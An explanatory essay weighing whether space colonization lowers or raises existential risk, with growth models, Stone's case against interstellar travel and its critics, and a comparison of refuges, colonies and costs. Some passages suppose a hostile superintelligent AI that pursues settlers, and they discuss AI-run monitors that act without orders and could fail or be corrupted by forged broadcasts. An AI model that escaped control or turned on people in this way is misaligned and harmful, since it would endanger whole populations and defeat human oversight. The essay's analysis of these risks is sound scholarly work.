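Each new colony could help people survive a catastrophe elsewhere, but someone there could also cause one. Advocates of escape usually count only the improved chance of survival. Which effect is larger depends on how many colonies there are and what their inhabitants can build.

### Two models of growth

In the first model, colonies fail independently. Each one dies out at a rate *d* and founds new ones at a rate *b*. Let *q* be the probability that a line of colonies started by a single one eventually disappears. Either the first colony dies before it founds another, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or it founds a second one first. In that case two independent lines must both die out, so

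*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*).

If *b* is larger than *d*, the solution is *q* = *d*/*b*. Otherwise, the line is certain to die out. Suppose that colonies last 2,000 years on average and that each founds a new one every 1,000 years. A line that starts with one colony then has a 50% chance of dying out. In this model, the risk falls as the number of colonies grows, and a line that starts with ten has a (*d*/*b*)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of dying out.

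In the second model, each colony also has a small chance *g* each year of releasing something that kills the people in all of them, such as a berserker. This is a galactic existential risk, one able to destroy a civilisation however many star systems it occupies. With *N* colonies, the chance of getting through *t* years without a release is

e^(−*gNt*).

The odds of a release become even after about 0.69/(*gN*) years.

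| Star systems | Even odds if *g* is one in a billion | Even odds if *g* is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 690 million years | 690 billion years |
| 1,000 | 690,000 years | 690 million years |
| 100,000 | 7,000 years | 7 million years |
| 100 billion | 2.5 days | 7 years |

In this model, spreading to more systems increases the danger. With 100 billion systems, somebody would release the machines almost at once, although they would still need many thousands of years to cross the galaxy.

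A real civilisation would start with few colonies. Suppose settlers spread from Earth at 0.017*c*, as the front did in the earlier example, and occupy every star they reach. If *g* is one in a billion, the chance that a release has happened reaches 50% after about 13,500 years, by which time they occupy about 200,000 systems within 230 light years. Because the number of colonies grows so quickly, making *g* sixteen times smaller would only double that time.

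### The safest number of worlds

The philosopher Toby Ord combined the two effects in a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. In his example, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. If any planet survives the century, its people resettle the others. With *n* planets, the total risk per century is roughly

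0.1ⁿ + *n* × 10⁻⁶.

| Planets | All fail separately | One destroys them all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

In Ord's example, a civilisation is safest with six planets, and by about 100,000 it has lost nearly all the safety it gained by spreading beyond the first. Ord chose the inputs arbitrarily, but the pattern does not depend much on them. If the chance of destroying every planet were a thousand times smaller, the safest number would rise only from six to nine.

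A civilisation that spreads to other systems may outlast one that stays on its home planet, even if it is sure to destroy itself eventually. A single planet with a 10% risk per century has a 50% chance of lasting about 660 years, while the 100,000 systems in the second model have a 50% chance of lasting 7,000. Staying on Earth would be safer only if people could reduce Earth's risk to below one in 10,000 a year.

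Ord doubted that a larger population has the same effect on the danger as more star systems. Doubling the number of independently governed systems might double the danger, but doubling the population of a well-governed system need not, because that system can restrain its most reckless citizen.

### Stone's case against interstellar travel

Ord was responding to a 2025 essay by Jordan Stone, who was then a PhD student. Stone sorts threats by how far they reach. Nuclear war, supervolcanoes and asteroids threaten one planet. A nearby supernova could destroy a civilisation with a few star systems, but not one spread across the galaxy. The other ten threats might destroy a civilisation of any size. For each of these, Stone guessed the chance that it is possible and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened. The last column gives the product of the two.

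| Threat | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
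| Social collapse or loss of values | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Vacuum decay would be a collapse of empty space into a more stable state, spreading at the speed of light and tearing matter apart. Stone used 10% as a placeholder for most of the speculative physics, but would have chosen a figure nearer 1% to be conservative.

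If the ten threats were independent, these guesses would imply a 99.6% chance that at least one is both possible and lethal. But the three largest guesses, for AI, replicating machines and aliens, all rely on Stone's belief that attackers will eventually beat any defence, so they are likely to be right or wrong together.

Stone then argues that a galactic catastrophe becomes almost certain given enough star systems and enough time, however small the chance that any one system starts it. The argument hardly depends on the motive, though Stone thinks the most likely one is a wish to end suffering on a vast scale by ending all life. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of, and Stone assumes that the list contains fewer than half of all the dangers.

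The essay therefore calls for a ban on interstellar travel until people have designed a government that could prevent such catastrophes. It would have to:

1. spread ahead of the settlers, or with them;
2. withstand anyone who tried to overthrow, manipulate or avoid it;
3. know every route to a galactic catastrophe or to astronomical suffering;
4. observe any activity along those routes;
5. have the power to stop it;
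6. find new alien civilisations and either cooperate with them or absorb them.

Stone remarks that the third, fourth and fifth requirements more or less describe God, and suggests that people may need a superintelligence before they leave. The requirements would have to be met before the first mission leaves, because its colonies could found others without permission from Earth. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median date of 2248 for that mission. Stone accepts that faster ships could probably catch the first settlers and invite them to join, but the settlers might refuse.

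### Objections and a change of view

One reader, Michael St Jules, objected that the accumulation argument treats an unknown risk as a known one. If *g* is equally likely to be zero or one in a billion, the chance of survival never falls below 50%. If 100,000 systems then go unharmed for 7,000 years, the probability that *g* is zero rises from 50% to 67%.

Stone replied that a civilisation could hardly tell a coin that always lands heads from one that does so 99.9999999% of the time. Growth makes this harder, because a small civilisation's safe record is weak evidence about a large one. Those 100,000 systems would have 700 million years of experience between them, but a civilisation of 100 million systems would accumulate that much every seven years.

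Other readers expected people to solve the problem before it arose. Lukas Finnveden thought interstellar travel was so difficult that very capable AI would come first and have plenty of time to find an answer. On the website LessWrong, a reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* made a similar point, adding that a superintelligence would already control the colonies' physical surroundings. Stone answered that an earlier burst of AI progress might make a mission possible before superintelligence existed. This could happen, but the settlers would need enough time to get out of reach before superintelligence arrived.

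Finnveden also questioned the list. The 50% figure for vacuum decay came from a survey about whether it is possible in principle, and the respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it. Stone had assumed that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden's counterexample was a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, which physicists can describe even though the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter. He also expected an advanced civilisation to find and destroy self-replicating machines before they became strong enough to win.

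In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone (2026) moved some way towards these critics. Stone now puts the chance that galactic risks are real and able to destroy a civilisation at 20 to 70%, "depending on the day". Stone also leans towards thinking that defenders have the advantage in space, and calls self-replicating spacecraft "potentially easy to defend against", unless somebody releases them in uninhabited space and they have time to grow. Stone's list of main worries now includes ideas so harmful and contagious that they could bring down any society that heard them.

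The change matters most for replicating machines, which had one of the highest scores in the original table. Vacuum decay is still as bad as before if anyone can trigger it, because nobody could see it coming or stop it.

### Distrust between colonies

In 2018, the philosopher Émile Torres reached a conclusion like Stone's by considering how colonies would treat each other. Torres argued in Nautilus that people would diverge into new species because they would live in different environments and redesign their own bodies and minds, and that these species would barely understand one another's cultures. A colony that armed itself for defence would look threatening to its neighbours, who would arm in response. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

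On Earth, a state with police and courts can keep people from attacking each other. Torres doubted that any government could do this between stars. A ship that left Earth in 2018 at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive at Gliese 581, about 20 light years away, around 2098. News of its arrival would reach Earth around 2118. Deterrence would be unreliable too, because among billions of civilisations a victim might not know whom to strike back at. Even a peaceful colony might then decide to attack first.

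Danaher (2018), in *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, points out that this shows only that nobody could rule out a war, not that one is likely. He thinks isolation makes war less likely, since colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about. But he also reports a motive from Torres's longer paper that doesn't depend on a quarrel over resources, which is that a colony might come to believe it should end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer.

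Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, raises several objections to the argument. After a long, resource-intensive voyage, raiders would face a whole planetary system whose defenders could destroy anything worth taking. The raiders could have used the resources of billions of undefended stars instead. He also notes that people on Earth will diversify as technology changes them, and their enemies there will be much closer, so staying home would not protect them if diversity leads to war.

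Ćirković's arguments about plunder are convincing, but they do not cover an attacker who acts from fear or wants to end all life. He also dismisses weapons that could destroy a galaxy, calculating that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release. But berserkers would need to kill only the inhabitants, and could draw their energy from each star they reached.

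The political scientist Daniel Deudney is more concerned with settlements close to Earth. His *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that space colonies would themselves create severe threats to human survival. He compares a settled solar system to the Polynesian islands "with hydrogen bombs", and expects energy beams to cross the inner solar system in about the time missiles now take to cross Earth. According to The Space Review, he would put off settlement for at least several centuries.

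Distance is a reason to prefer Deudney's argument to Torres's as a guide to the near future. Earth and Mars are close enough to fight a war and would have shared interests to fight over. Colonies 200 light years apart would have few such interests, and if one launched an attack at half the speed of light, the other could have 200 years of warning.

### Colonies that cut themselves off

Another philosopher, David Thorstad, doubts that settling space would make humanity much safer. He raises this doubt while criticising longtermists, who give great weight to the far future and therefore to reducing existential risk. Thorstad argues that if the risk stays high, there probably won't be a long future to protect, so preventing one catastrophe achieves less than longtermists suppose. Their case is much stronger if the period of high risk will soon end, but he does not expect space colonies to end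 it.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that only a few settlements have to survive. Some people would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and would refuse all contact with other worlds. A hostile AI or a dangerous idea can spread by radio only if somebody receives it. If there were enough settlements, a minority that managed to cut themselves off could have a very long future.

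One reader objected that a hostile AI would not need a receiver because it could send killer probes. Rendall thought the AI would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlements, and that settlements able to see the probes coming might defeat them. He also suggested that some settlements might survive after giving up modern technology. But people on an airless world cannot live without advanced machinery, and a settlement with no telescopes or weapons could not defend itself.

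Isolation would not stop a machine that mines every asteroid it finds. It also makes the second model's problem worse, because an isolated colony would keep out inspectors, and nobody outside would know what its people were building.

### Attack and defence

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, argue that a civilisation becomes safer as it grows. A self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars could repopulate Earth after a disaster, and colonies at other stars would survive a disaster that destroyed the solar system. They think even berserkers would eventually fail, because colonies on the far side of the galaxy would have millions of years to improve their technology before the machines arrived.

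Distant colonies would have time to improve their defences against slow machines, but berserkers advancing at 0.99*c* would cross the galaxy in about 100,000 years. A colony ten light years from the launch would have only about ten years to prepare. Distance also protects colonies only while technology keeps improving, because a berserker built at the limits of physics would never become obsolete.

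Wright and colleagues accept that berserkers might adapt on the way, but argue that such machines would then count as a galaxy-spanning civilisation themselves. That is a fair reply in a paper about why astronomers see no aliens, but the machines would still threaten the colonists.

Stone originally argued that destruction outpaces defence, since countries took centuries to build and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. This compares the speed of destroying with the speed of building, but colonists need to know whether an attacker can overcome people who are prepared. Rendall reports that most scholars of war who use the idea of an offence-defence balance think it tends to favour the defence.

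Distance makes some attacks much harder. An attacker ten light years away sees a target as it was ten years ago, and a laser beam needs another ten years to reach it. In those 20 years a space habitat accelerating at a millionth of Earth's gravity could move 2 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected it, further than Saturn is from the Sun. Planets cannot change course like this, so settlers would be safer from beams in many small habitats.

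A self-replicating probe avoids the problem of aiming because it comes close to its target, but it would start out weak. If it weighed 100 tonnes and the defenders had a billion tonnes of machinery, it would need 23 doublings to match them, which would take 23 years at one a year. It would also become easier to find as it grew. At 14 watts per kilogram, the figure for Freitas's factory, its waste heat would rise from 1.4 megawatts to about 1.5 terawatts in 20 years. In an empty system, however, nobody would be watching, and the probe could use up a whole asteroid belt before it attacked its neighbours. Stone made an exception for this case in 2026.

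The second model assumes that a release always kills everyone. Suppose instead that each colony has an independent chance *s* of surviving. The chance that all *N* colonies die is then

(1 − *s*)^*N*.

If *s* is only 1%, the chance that a single release kills all of 1,000 colonies is about 0.004%. More colonies still mean more releases, but the chance that any one release kills everyone falls much faster than the number of releases rises, so spreading out again lowers the total risk.

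However, colonies that used the same AI or the same defences would not be independent, and one machine might defeat them all. If the probability that a released machine could do that is *k*, the danger from each colony falls from *g* to *gk*. With *k* at 1%, 100,000 systems would have even odds of lasting 700,000 years, a hundred times longer than before. Different defences would lower *k*, so the diversity that Torres fears could also protect the colonies.

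### Policing the stars

Police from a neighbouring star would arrive too late. If a dangerous machine began copying itself ten light years away, they would not know for ten years, and ships at 0.99*c* would need about another ten to get there. If the machines doubled in number every year, a 100-tonne machine and its copies would by then total about 100 million tonnes. Ships at 0.1*c* would arrive 110 years after the copying began, by which time the machines could have consumed a whole asteroid belt.

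Each star system, inhabited or not, would therefore need its own monitors, probably run by AI, with authority to act without waiting for orders. The founders would have to agree on the rules before the first ship left, because they could not enforce new ones on colonies that had already become independent. They could broadcast changes later, but a broadcast would take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and a forged one could corrupt every monitor it reached.

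Stone considers a limit on how much energy or matter each civilisation may own, with one enforcer allowed more. This might prevent catastrophes that need the power of a star. The limit would do little about self-replicating machines, which can start from a small seed, and Stone's proposal leaves them aside. Neighbouring civilisations could enforce the limit together instead, but among billions of civilisations, a few would probably ignore it and pool their resources.

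The monitors would have to be very reliable. Ord notes that if people settled 100 billion worlds and wanted a total risk of 1% per century, the risk on each world could be at most one in 10 trillion per century. Without monitors, a *g* of one in a billion per year gives each world a risk of one in 10 million per century. The monitors could therefore miss no more than one in a million of the releases that would otherwise happen.

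They would also be a danger themselves, since they would have weapons and would copy themselves to every star. If they miss a share *m* of releases and have their own chance *v* each year of causing a galactic catastrophe, the danger from each system changes from *g* to *gm* + *v*. Policing makes people safer only if

*v* < *g*(1 − *m*).

With *g* at one in a billion, a monitor would have to be less likely than that to go wrong in any year.

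A police force that nobody can overthrow could also become a permanent tyranny, which could itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Deudney sees a similar danger inside each colony because, as Bowen explains in a review of *Dark Skies*, a few people in a space habitat would control everyone's air, water and light. Ćirković thinks trying to suppress diversity is worse than the danger diversity poses, and blames enforced uniformity for many of history's greatest crimes.

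Two of Stone's readers looked for milder arrangements. Jacob Watts imagined monitors that look only for particular weapons, immediately delete everything else they see, and alert others instead of acting alone. This would protect privacy, but an alert sent to another star would arrive too late to help against a machine that doubles every year. Aviel Parrack proposed letting only machines with tightly limited goals use force, while people kept almost every other freedom and could amend the rules. He wanted some policing even if defenders have the advantage, because outsiders would then be unable to rescue people from a colony that tortured them.

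People could also reduce the number of places able to cause a catastrophe. Ord suggests sending only robots to most systems, or settling them with people who either use simple technology or live in virtual worlds and cannot affect anything outside them. This would keep *N* small in the second model. But such settlements could not build their own defences, so they would add little to humanity's chances of survival.

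### Whether the danger lasts for ever

The two models differ on whether *g* stays above zero forever. If *g* never falls below some fixed positive level, however low, the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero for any number of colonies, and adding colonies makes extinction come sooner.

But *g* can stay above zero as long as it falls fast enough that the danger, added up over all colonies and all future years, stays finite. Suppose 100,000 systems start with *g* at one in a billion and halve it every thousand years. The chance that a release ever happens is then about 13%. If the number of systems also doubled every thousand years, the two changes would cancel out and a release would again become certain.

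For self-replicating machines, *g* could fall if defences improved until no machine could beat them all, or if monitoring became nearly perfect. Stone's sequel adds that it might also fall if advanced civilisations came to agree enough about what matters that none wanted to destroy the rest. For vacuum decay, *g* can be zero only if nobody can trigger it or if everybody able to do so is stopped in time. Physicists do not yet know whether vacuum decay is possible.

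The answer makes little difference when there are few colonies. Ćirković mentions a test under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural one. That is traditionally an asteroid impact that kills everyone, which has a chance of about one in 100 million a year. If *g* is one in a billion, ten colonies would just reach that limit, and a hundred thousand would bring the risk to 10,000 times the limit.

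## When escape from Earth is still a reasonable response

A handful of colonies would add little danger. Whether to build the first one depends mainly on how much protection it would give, how soon, and what else people could do with the same money.

### What a second world buys

Suppose that Earth and Mars each have a 1% risk per century of losing all their people, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of losing both populations in the same century is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, a hundredth of the risk with one world. Common-cause risks do not shrink in this way. If each world's total risk is *r*, and a share *f* of it comes from events that destroy both worlds, the chance of losing both is about

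*fr* + ((1 − *f*)*r*)².

| Share of the risk that is common-cause | Chance of losing both worlds in a century |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% |

The survivors must also resettle the lost world. If they always do so before the next century begins, humanity lasts a million years on average, compared with 10,000 years on one world. If they never do, the average is only about 15,000 years, because after the first loss everyone is on a single planet. A useful colony must therefore be able to send people and machines back to Earth, which takes far more industry than feeding itself.

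In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI with the wrong goals at one in ten. That leaves 1/6 − 1/10 = 1/15, or 40% of the total, for everything else. If a hostile AI would follow people everywhere, escaping Earth can address at most that 40%.

Asteroids, the usual example, make up almost none of it. Ord put the risk from all natural disasters at about one in 10,000, and attributed most of the rest to engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies. Some of those could reach a colony too. Timing lowers the figure further. If the risk stayed level all century and a colony became self-sustaining halfway through, the colony could address at most 20%.

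These numbers are one philosopher's judgement, made before the AI systems of the mid-2020s existed. In a 2024 talk, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he had put each at only about one in a thousand, so the changes hardly affect the total. His estimate for AI matters much more. If the other risks stay the same, an AI risk of one in twenty would raise the ceiling from 40% to 57%, and a risk of one in five would lower it to 25%.

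### The case for a second world

*The Economist* called Musk's fear of extinction misplaced, arguing that a pandemic or a nuclear war might kill billions but would not kill everyone. In *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, on the Oxford Uehiro blog, Anders Sandberg defended Musk's plan to settle other planets, replying that a disaster with survivors could still destroy civilisation and leave them much more vulnerable to the next one.

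Sandberg's best argument is that a refuge away from Earth can help against dangers nobody has thought of, as long as those dangers stay on Earth. Preventive measures usually work against only one danger; a vaccine, for example, doesn't prevent war. He puts the natural risk of extinction at no more than one in a million a year, but people invent new risks far faster than nature produces them. A century ago there were no nuclear weapons or designer pathogens, and nobody could deflect an asteroid.

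He also expects distance to help, because spacecraft act as a natural quarantine, slow communication limits the spread of dangerous information, and an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. Slow communication is a weak protection, though, since a delay of a few minutes would hinder a live conversation but not a computer virus.

Sandberg accepts that a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone, but he thinks people spread across several worlds would have more time to respond. A single town on Mars might gain only the months the machines took to travel there. The extra time would be more useful if settlers had already moved on to asteroids and other habitats, as he expects. He also claims that a second world would at least halve the total risk. That is true only if about half the risk or more is confined to one planet, but by Ord's figures that share is 40% at most.

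In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb argues that Mars may be worth settling even if it is a poor refuge, because its ice could supply rocket fuel for journeys to better ones. He concedes that asteroids or the moons of Mars, with their weaker gravity, might make better fuel depots. He also argues that people cannot wait for a known threat, because a colony started only after astronomers had found an asteroid heading for Earth might not be finished in time. He compares waiting to buying health insurance only on one's deathbed.

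Four years later, in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb agreed with Ord that settlement removes only the part of the risk that worlds do not share. He also argued that even a small reduction might be worth a great deal. If humanity has a 1% chance of lasting the billion years that Earth stays habitable, with 10 billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is 10¹⁵. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth about a billion lives. But any other way of lowering the risk by the same amount would be worth just as much, so this calculation is no reason to choose a colony over a vaccine or a bunker.

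### Refuges on Earth

A refuge on Earth could be an underground shelter, an island or a polar base with its own food, power and trained crew. It would cost far less than a settlement on Mars, as Sandberg acknowledges. One of his readers argued that Earth after a full nuclear exchange and a massive pandemic would still seem like paradise next to Mars. Earth would still have air, water and normal gravity, and survivors could walk outside.

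The philosopher Ian Stoner made a similar point about asteroids in 2017, writing that the dinosaurs died because "they lacked blankets". Gottlieb replies that the real alternative to a space programme is a huge series of bunkers stocked for thousands of years, which makes the choice harder. But dust and soot from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs probably darkened the sky for years or decades, so people would need to shelter for much less time than he supposes.

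Gottlieb also cites a 2015 paper in which Nick Beckstead questions how much refuges would help. A refuge changes humanity's fate only if the people inside recover from a catastrophe and nobody else does. Submarine crews, remote islanders and staff at Antarctic stations might survive many disasters anyway. This doubt is fair, but it also applies to a colony on Mars.

The biggest advantage of refuges is speed. In the following example, the risk is the same every year and comes only from catastrophes that would spare Mars. A refuge is ready in 10 years and saves humanity in 60% of cases, while a colony takes 80 years but saves humanity in 90%. All four numbers are assumptions.

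| Option | Share of the risk removed over 100 years | Share removed over 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Refuge only | 54% | 59% |
| Colony only | 18% | 76% |
| Both, if they fail independently | 61% | 89% |

The colony protects people better than the refuge only after 220 years. Refuges are therefore the better first step for people worried about this century, but people who expect the danger to last for many centuries have a good reason to build both.

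Sandberg told his reader that enclosed habitats developed for Mars would also make excellent refuges on Earth. Engineers could test the same habitats in Antarctica, without a rocket and with a much better chance of rescue, though he may well be right that space is the more exciting reason to develop them. Another reader pointed out that no Antarctic settlement supports itself yet. Until one does, it is hard to believe that a colony on Mars will support itself soon.

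### Cost, delay and competing uses for the money

Launching cargo has become much cheaper. Gottlieb's 2023 paper gives $54,500 a kilogram for NASA's space shuttle, about a twentieth of that for SpaceX's Falcon 9, and a target of $10 for Starship, the company's giant reusable rocket. Suppose a self-sustaining city needs a million tonnes of cargo, a figure Musk has used. Lifting it into low Earth orbit would cost about $2.7 trillion at the Falcon 9 price and $10 billion at the Starship target. Sending it on to Mars would cost several times more, since each ship would need tanker flights to refuel it in orbit.

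Scientific American added that nobody had shown how to turn Martian ice and carbon dioxide into fuel for the return trip, and that Starship still needed a life-support system proven safe enough for a crew. It also said that no working spacecraft could carry people into deep space. NASA has since flown four astronauts around the Moon, but their capsule could not support a crew all the way to Mars.

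Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. Gottlieb suggests that if they cannot, colonists could build reproduction centres in orbit that spin to imitate Earth's gravity. The colony's survival would then depend on a second, very complicated piece of machinery.

Even if everything works, the project is slow. Cannon and Britt estimate that a Martian colony would need at least a century before it could feed a million people. It would need support from Earth for decades, and new governments or company owners could withdraw it. Gottlieb gives the example of Richard Nixon cancelling the Apollo programme. A half-finished colony, unlike a half-finished bunker, would contain people who needed supplies or rescue.

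One calculation by Sandberg would justify almost any price for a second living planet. He estimates that the European Union spends about €11.5 billion a year on the environment for its own sake. Paying that much each year for a second living planet would total about €10¹⁹ over a billion years, more than 100,000 times the world economy. But this result depends on giving distant years the same weight as this one. If people discounted the future by 1% a year, the planet would be worth about €1.15 trillion, ten million times less. Sandberg knows this but argues against discounting, because people in the far future will presumably want to be alive as much as people do now.

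The money might also do more good elsewhere. If a fixed budget covers every existential risk, a colony competes for funding with vaccines, arms control and AI safety. Gottlieb doubts that the budget is fixed. He agrees with Ord that space settlement inspires people who would not otherwise pay to reduce such risks, and might even increase the total budget.

How much this matters depends on where the money comes from. Let *e*_c be the reduction in risk per dollar spent on a colony, *e*_p the reduction per dollar spent on prevention, and *x* the share of the colony's budget that would otherwise have gone to prevention. The colony lowers the total risk if

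*e*_c > *x* *e*_p.

If prevention is five times as effective per dollar, a colony is still worthwhile as long as less than a fifth of its budget comes from prevention. A colony funded by a rocket company's profits would probably pass this test, but a Moon city funded by cutting a government's biosecurity programme would not. Skilled people are harder to replace than money, especially engineers who could work on either AI safety or automating a colony.

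### The options compared

The ratings in this table assume that each option already exists and works as intended.

| Threat | Prevention | Refuge on Earth | Archive off Earth | Moon or Mars colony | Colony at another star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Strong, with early detection | Strong | Helps survivors rebuild | Strong | Strong |
| Nuclear war | Partial | Strong if nobody targets it | Helps survivors rebuild | Strong if it stays neutral | Strong |
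| Engineered pandemic | Partial | Strong if it closes in time | Helps survivors rebuild | Strong if it turns ships away | Strong |
| Self-replicating machines that eat living things | Partial | Weak | None | Strong unless somebody brings them | Strong |
| Self-replicating machines that mine rock in space | Partial | Weak once they reach Earth | None, and they might mine it | Weak, as they might come there first | Partial, while it stays ahead of them |
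| Hostile AI | Uncertain, but better than the alternatives | Weak | None | Weak unless the AI stays on Earth | Weak, but buys time |
| Unforeseen danger | None until somebody recognises it | Partial | Some help if anyone survives | Partial | Partial to strong |
| Brightening Sun | Speculative | None | None | Temporary | Strong |

A colony on the Moon or Mars is clearly better than a refuge on Earth against machines that eat living things, because people in the refuge would have no living world to return to. A colony would also be clearly better against a pathogen that stayed in soil and water longer than the refuge's supplies lasted. A good refuge does nearly as well against asteroids and nuclear war, for much less money.

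Self-replicating machines that mine rock would probably reach settlers in the asteroid belt before anyone on Earth, which is a reason to stay on Earth rather than move to the belt. Stopping the machines early would protect people in both places.

Archives like those Musk proposes are by far the cheapest way to use space, and they make the most sense alongside a refuge whose crew has the equipment to read them.

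### Whether leaving abandons others

*The Economist* also called it ignoble to hide from extinction, and said it was better for the best and brightest to share Earth's risks than to run away from them. Sandberg replies that it is ignoble only to abandon others. He gives the example of Japanese villagers who move uphill, above the stones that mark how far past tsunamis reached. Their neighbours may find them too cautious, but nobody would call them ignoble.

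The first settlers would hardly be escaping to safety, since they would be hundreds of millions of kilometres from the nearest hospital. Sandberg expects the most driven and risk-taking people to go, not the best and brightest. Even if Mars became a second Silicon Valley, its people could send help after a disaster on Earth. Everyone would also benefit from belonging to a species less likely to die out.

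A backup can make humanity safer without making each person safer. If having one made governments on Earth less careful, and Earth's risk rose from 1% to 2% a century, the chance of losing both worlds would be only 0.02%, far below the original 1%. But each of the eight billion people on Earth would face twice the danger. This is the strongest form of the charge that settlers are abandoning Earth. Settlers and their sponsors could answer it by supporting efforts to prevent disasters on Earth, but anyone who built dangerous AI here while reserving a place on Mars would find it hard to answer.

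A reader of Sandberg's post feared that people would fight over who gets to leave Earth. If people believe that disaster is certain and places are few, competition for those places could make conflict more likely. Moving just 1% of humanity would take 800,000 flights with 100 passengers each, so almost everyone will stay on Earth, even if they can afford to leave. Musk nevertheless seems to think there will be room for everyone. In a December 2026 interview, translated in 凤凰网's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026), he predicted a "universal epic income" that would let anyone go to the Moon or Mars.

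Stoner's moral objection is that a colony would contaminate all of Mars. He argues that people should not damage an object of scientific interest unless they have no adequate alternative. Gottlieb responds with a thought experiment in which archaeologists find a new pyramid containing the best hope of a cure for cancer, but can reach it only by destroying the pyramid. He thinks they should destroy it, and that saving the human race is an even stronger reason to accept such damage. The comparison works only if a colony is the best hope of saving humanity. If refuges on Earth would provide most of the same protection, there is much less reason to contaminate Mars. In a later paper, Gottlieb allows that finding microbes on Mars could justify a delay to study them, but not if an asteroid were due to destroy life on Earth within 20 years.

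### Settle now or wait

One reason to wait is that future people will probably be richer and know more. Sandberg also suggests that working out what to do may deserve priority over settling Mars now. But there are reasons to start some of the work early. Nobody knows when a catastrophe will come, and extra money for any one safeguard eventually achieves less and less.

Claims that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period do not make starting a colony much more urgent. If the danger peaks in the next few decades, a colony that takes a century to build will come too late. If the danger lasts for many centuries, a short delay makes relatively little difference. An early start matters most when the danger will still be high around the time the colony is finished.

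The two costs can go into one comparison. Let *h* be the yearly risk of a catastrophe that humanity would survive only if it had a colony, and *T* the length of the delay in years. Let *q* be the probability that settlement causes an irreversible catastrophe of its own, such as the release of self-replicating machines that nobody can stop. Waiting is better if

*q*(now) − *q*(later) > *hT*.

Ord's figures put the risk from causes other than AI at about 7% a century. If a Mars colony would save humanity in half of those cases, *h* is about 0.03% a year, and a 50-year delay adds 1.7 percentage points to the risk. Waiting then makes sense only if it would lower the danger from settlement by more than that. It probably would not lower the danger that much for one or two colonies within reach of Earth.

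The result for other stars is very different. Once a colony on Mars existed, a colony at another star would add protection mainly against rare natural events, such as a nearby supernova, and against wars that spread across the solar system. If only natural events counted, Sandberg's limit of one in a million a year would mean that a 50-year delay added at most 0.005 percentage points of risk. Even a slight chance of making the first departure safer would then justify waiting.

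Leaving for another star is also much harder to reverse. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which suggests that a government can control places up to about three months away by message and six months away by army. Mars is near the edge of that range, at minutes away by radio and around seven months by ship, while Proxima Centauri is far outside it. Earth could amend the rules for Mars after a mistake, but colonies at other stars could ignore the changes. Stone's argument that small risks accumulate across many systems would then begin to apply.

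Governing self-replicating machines before settling Mars is difficult because the simplest control, making the machines depend on parts from Earth, would keep the colony from being self-sustaining. A true backup needs industry that can reproduce itself. The settlers could still leave some essential steps to human workers, so that the industry could grow only as fast as the population. At 3% growth a year, a population doubles in about 23 years, compared with the one year NASA's team aimed for with its lunar factory. Slower growth would make the colony more expensive and delay its independence, but it would give people decades to notice a problem.

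Waiting for safe AI may not delay settlement. Suppose a colony takes 100 years with ordinary engineering but only 20 with the help of a reliable AI, and such an AI arrives in 30 years. People who waited would finish in 50 years, half the time needed by people who started at once and refused its help. If the AI never came, those who waited would have lost 30 years. A sensible compromise is to begin with work that will be useful either way, such as closed life support and research on reproduction in low gravity, and decide later whether to build a large colony.

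Deudney worries that settlers would abandon legal limits on superintelligent AI once they were far from Earth. Gottlieb finds this puzzling, because a hostile AI would threaten them wherever they lived. He also expects superintelligence, if it comes, to arrive before settlement or at the same time. But a colony short of workers might take the risk. An agreement on AI would be easier to reach while the settlers still depended on Earth for supplies.

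### When each side is right

Supporters of escape are right if much of the existential risk is local to Earth and will last for centuries. The colony must also become fully independent, offer something that refuges cannot, and draw little money or talent away from prevention. Under those conditions, it makes sense to start early, even though the colony might never be needed.

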